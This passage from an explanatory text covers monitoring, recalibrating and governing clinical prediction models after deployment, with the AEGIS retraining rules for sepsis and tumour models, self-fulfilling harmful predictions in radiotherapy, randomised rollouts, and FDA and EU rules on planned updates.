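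Even if the leaders were a random sample, there were so few of them that the 44 per cent would have a margin of error of about 19 points. Many were also describing tools that write clinical notes, the most common kind in the survey, rather than risk models.

The 92 per cent figure seems to conflict with the remark by Wong and colleagues that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally. Part of the explanation may be that some of the leaders used "validation" to mean checking that the tool fits the workflow, while others meant tracking accuracy, bias and safety over time. A hospital that checks only workflow fit could truthfully report that it evaluates its tools, even if it has never compared a prediction with an outcome.

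### What to track and when to act

After a hospital starts using a model, it should monitor more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists calibration, how often alerts occur and how often doctors override them, the burden of false alarms, further tests that result, patient outcomes, and performance in subgroups. Subgroups matter because a model can remain accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital or with one generation of equipment.

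Staff can check sepsis predictions within days, but it takes ten years to check those from the heart-risk equations. In the meantime, staff can watch for changes in the inputs, the spread of predicted risks and the number of alerts. Such changes are an early warning, but they don't prove that the predictions have become wrong.

| What staff find | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Ranking is still good, but risks are too high or too low overall | Recalibrate |
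| Ranking has worsened, or errors are concentrated in patients with particular inputs | Refit the model, perhaps with new inputs |
| A laboratory test or diagnostic code has changed its meaning | Pause the model and repair the input |
| Patients are doing worse, or staff cannot handle the alerts | Withdraw the model or go back to an earlier version |

*Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends planning in advance either a way to restore the old version of a model or a procedure for working without it. It also notes that changes in scanners, disease frequency or workflow may each require revalidation.

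Updating too often also makes predictions worse. At the hospital with 1,000 operations a year, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths could easily be 20 per cent too high or too low by chance. A team that reset the average prediction every year to match the latest ratio would add that noise to every patient's prediction.

### AEGIS: a worked example

There is plenty of general advice on governing medical AI. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a review of 35 frameworks but notes that working implementations are rare. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) went further than most in *AEGIS*. They wrote explicit rules for a manufacturer that retrains its model as new data arrive, and applied the rules to past data.

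Each round of retraining uses three sets of patients. The first is the training set, which grows every round. The second is a "golden" set, which never changes and is used to test every new version. The third is the newest batch, which is used to check whether the patient population is changing and joins the training set in the next round. The rules for a new version are checked in order of seriousness, and the first one that applies determines what happens to that version. For a model that detects sepsis in intensive care, the main rules were as follows.

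| Decision on the new version | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the original model's 0.723 |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 |
| Approve | None of the above |

A separate alarm for the version already in use goes off if that version performs badly on the newest batch or if the drift score is above 0.90. The manufacturer can therefore get "approve" and an alarm together, which means the new version is acceptable but the old one may be unsafe.

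The drift score compares the newest batch with earlier patients on 34 inputs. For each input, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. The published scores appear to be the share of inputs that differ significantly; for example, 0.412 is 14 out of 34.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
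| 0 | Original model | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0 | Approve |
| 5 | Same hospital | 0.753 | 0.929 | 0 | Approve |
| 6 | A second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Clean batch, contaminated training set | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with distorted inputs | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean batch | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.029 | Approve |
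| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

Afdideh and colleagues designed rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so the results show that the software can produce all four decisions, but not that it would catch unplanned problems.

Round 8 is also odd, because the new version was approved even though it was less sensitive than the one sent for clinical review in round 7, and further below the original. The researchers report that without the alarm channel, the rules would have required clinical review. Adding an alarm for the old version thus made the new one easier to approve, which a manufacturer might not expect.

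In round 9, 14.4 per cent of patients without sepsis set off an alert, more than double the original 6.7 per cent. This version still passed the approval rules because its specificity was well above the floor of 0.60. The researchers describe all the thresholds as illustrative, and a hospital worried about false alarms would need a higher specificity floor.

They also tested the drift score on real differences between two hospitals. With batches of 200 patients, the score passed 0.30 for only 11 per cent of batches from the second hospital. With batches of 500, it did so every time. At each size, none of the 100 batches from the first hospital raised a false alarm, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent.

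The average score for the second hospital rose from 0.04 with 25 patients to 0.40 with 500 and 0.54 with 1,000, although the difference between the hospitals stayed the same. A larger batch makes smaller differences statistically significant, so a threshold for this score has a consistent meaning only if every batch is the same size.

The score measures only covariate shift, so it would miss a concept shift like the one in warfarin dosing. The sepsis model could not have given an early warning, because its inputs summarised each patient's whole stay in intensive care and included the length of that stay. A reviewer using PROBAST+AI would have to answer "no" to question 2.4.

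A second test, on a model that outlines brain tumours, shows a problem with keeping the golden set fixed. The measure was overlap with an expert's outline, where 1 is perfect. Between rounds 7 and 11, overlap fell from 0.742 to 0.707 on the golden set but rose from 0.892 to 0.931 on each new batch. The rules rejected every version from round 8 onwards. That was right if the golden set still represented the patients the model was meant for, but it may have blocked an improvement if the newer scans represented them better.

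### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Monitoring compares predictions with outcomes, but a useful alert changes the outcomes. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 20 per cent risk of a complication for 100 patients and a 5 per cent risk for another 900. The hospital then starts treating the high-risk patients, which halves their risk.

| | Before the alert | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among 100 high-risk patients | 20 | 10 |
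| Complications among 900 other patients | 45 | 45 |
| Observed ÷ predicted, high-risk patients | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Both calibration and ranking have worsened because the alert prevented ten complications. If the team recalibrates the model on the new data, it will predict a 10 per cent risk for the high-risk patients. With a threshold of 15 per cent, these patients will no longer receive treatment, and their risk will return to 20 per cent. Statin use may have lowered PREVENT's predictions in the same way, though less drastically.

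### Harmful predictions that come true

The opposite error is harder to notice. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To avoid overtreatment, it decides to reserve the therapy for those likely to live longest. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so these were the patients the therapy helped.

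For example, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the hospital treats anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 50 per cent.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% |
| Actual survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Predicted survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Actual survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
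| Deaths within six months | 90 | 110 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The model causes 20 more deaths and its AUROC rises by 0.10. Withholding treatment from patients who already have the worse outlook widens the gap between the groups, which makes them easier to rank. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUROC without extreme treatment effects.

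A calibration check would show a change, since the model predicted 40 survivors in the fast-growing group and only 20 survived. But a team that treats this as ordinary drift will refit the model to predict 20 per cent survival in that group. The model will then be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.75, and each later check will confirm its predictions, even though the patients who need radiotherapy will still not get it.

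Whether a rising AUROC is a bad sign depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom the model selects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple setting with two kinds of patient, where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Patients selected for treatment | Previous policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
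| High risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| High risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Low risk | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Low risk | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Most hospitals previously treated some patients and not others, so they cannot simply look up the answer. But the result shows that a fixed rule such as "investigate if the AUROC falls" would sometimes lead a hospital to withdraw a helpful model and keep a harmful one.

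They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed anyone's outcomes in this setting. The predictions matched the event rates under the old policy and match them under the new one, so the rates must be the same. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for decisions is too strong if treatment has drawbacks of its own. If radiotherapy had done nothing for fast-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same, but using the model would have spared those patients the side effects.

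### Finding out what the model changed

To separate the model's effect from the accuracy of its predictions, a hospital needs to know what would have happened without the model. One way to find out is to withhold the alert from a random share of patients, as Spotify withheld some recommendations. In the complication example, suppose the hospital withholds the alert from one in ten high-risk patients. To measure their risk to within 5 percentage points, it needs about 250 patients without the alert, and therefore about 2,500 high-risk patients in total. If the alert halves the risk, about 25 of the 250 will have a complication that the alert would have prevented. Withholding the alert is hard to justify once there is good evidence that it works.

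Silent running avoids that drawback. The model scores patients but staff do not see the results, so its predictions cannot affect treatment. A hospital can use this period to check calibration and choose a cut-off. But silent running delays any benefit from the model and does not show how doctors will respond to it. When Wong and colleagues tested the new Epic model, the old one kept running silently at every site, which made it possible to compare the two on the same patients.

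A randomised rollout measures the effect of using the model directly. The hospital switches it on in some wards before others, in random order, and compares patients' outcomes. The main cost is size, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients per ward and a correlation of ρ between them, a trial that randomises whole wards needs more patients than one that randomises individuals, by a factor of

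1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 200 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.01 between patients in the same ward, a trial that randomises wards needs about three times as many patients as one that randomises individuals. The developers may also replace the model before a long trial ends. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* suggests platform trials, which add each new version as an arm and drop old versions under rules fixed in advance. However, each extra arm leaves fewer patients for the others.

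### Rules on planned updates

By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning. Manufacturers could in principle let these devices learn continuously, but Farhad Abtahi, one of the AEGIS researchers, told the Greek news site Newsbeast that they lock most of them after approval.

According to Afdideh and colleagues, the FDA's August 2025 guidance, which is not legally binding, lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, the procedure for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

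The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation legally requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and keep their clinical evaluation up to date. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including post-market monitoring under Article 72, subject to transition periods. Under Article 43(4), changes that the manufacturer planned and documented in advance do not need a new conformity assessment. But Afdideh and colleagues stress that the EU has no equivalent of the American plan, and that it is unclear which changes count as a "substantial modification". *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* also lists the threshold for reapproval as an open question.

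Neither system specifies which measures should trigger an update or how far performance may fall. The rules also leave out many tools, and Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models in healthcare as largely unregulated.

Regulators may not hear about a gradual decline in a device's performance, even if the device is authorised. Babic and colleagues reviewed 943 adverse-event reports on 823 AI devices in the FDA's database, and pointed out that covariate shift and concept drift cannot be reported there because they are not adverse events. In the radiotherapy example, no single death would look like a device failure, since the model had predicted a poor outlook for these patients. In Europe, outsiders may not know which products to watch. According to Newsbeast, researchers in a 2026 study examined 1,546 software entries in the EU's device database. They found documented AI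 functions in 386 of the products, but could identify only 28 of these from the database alone.
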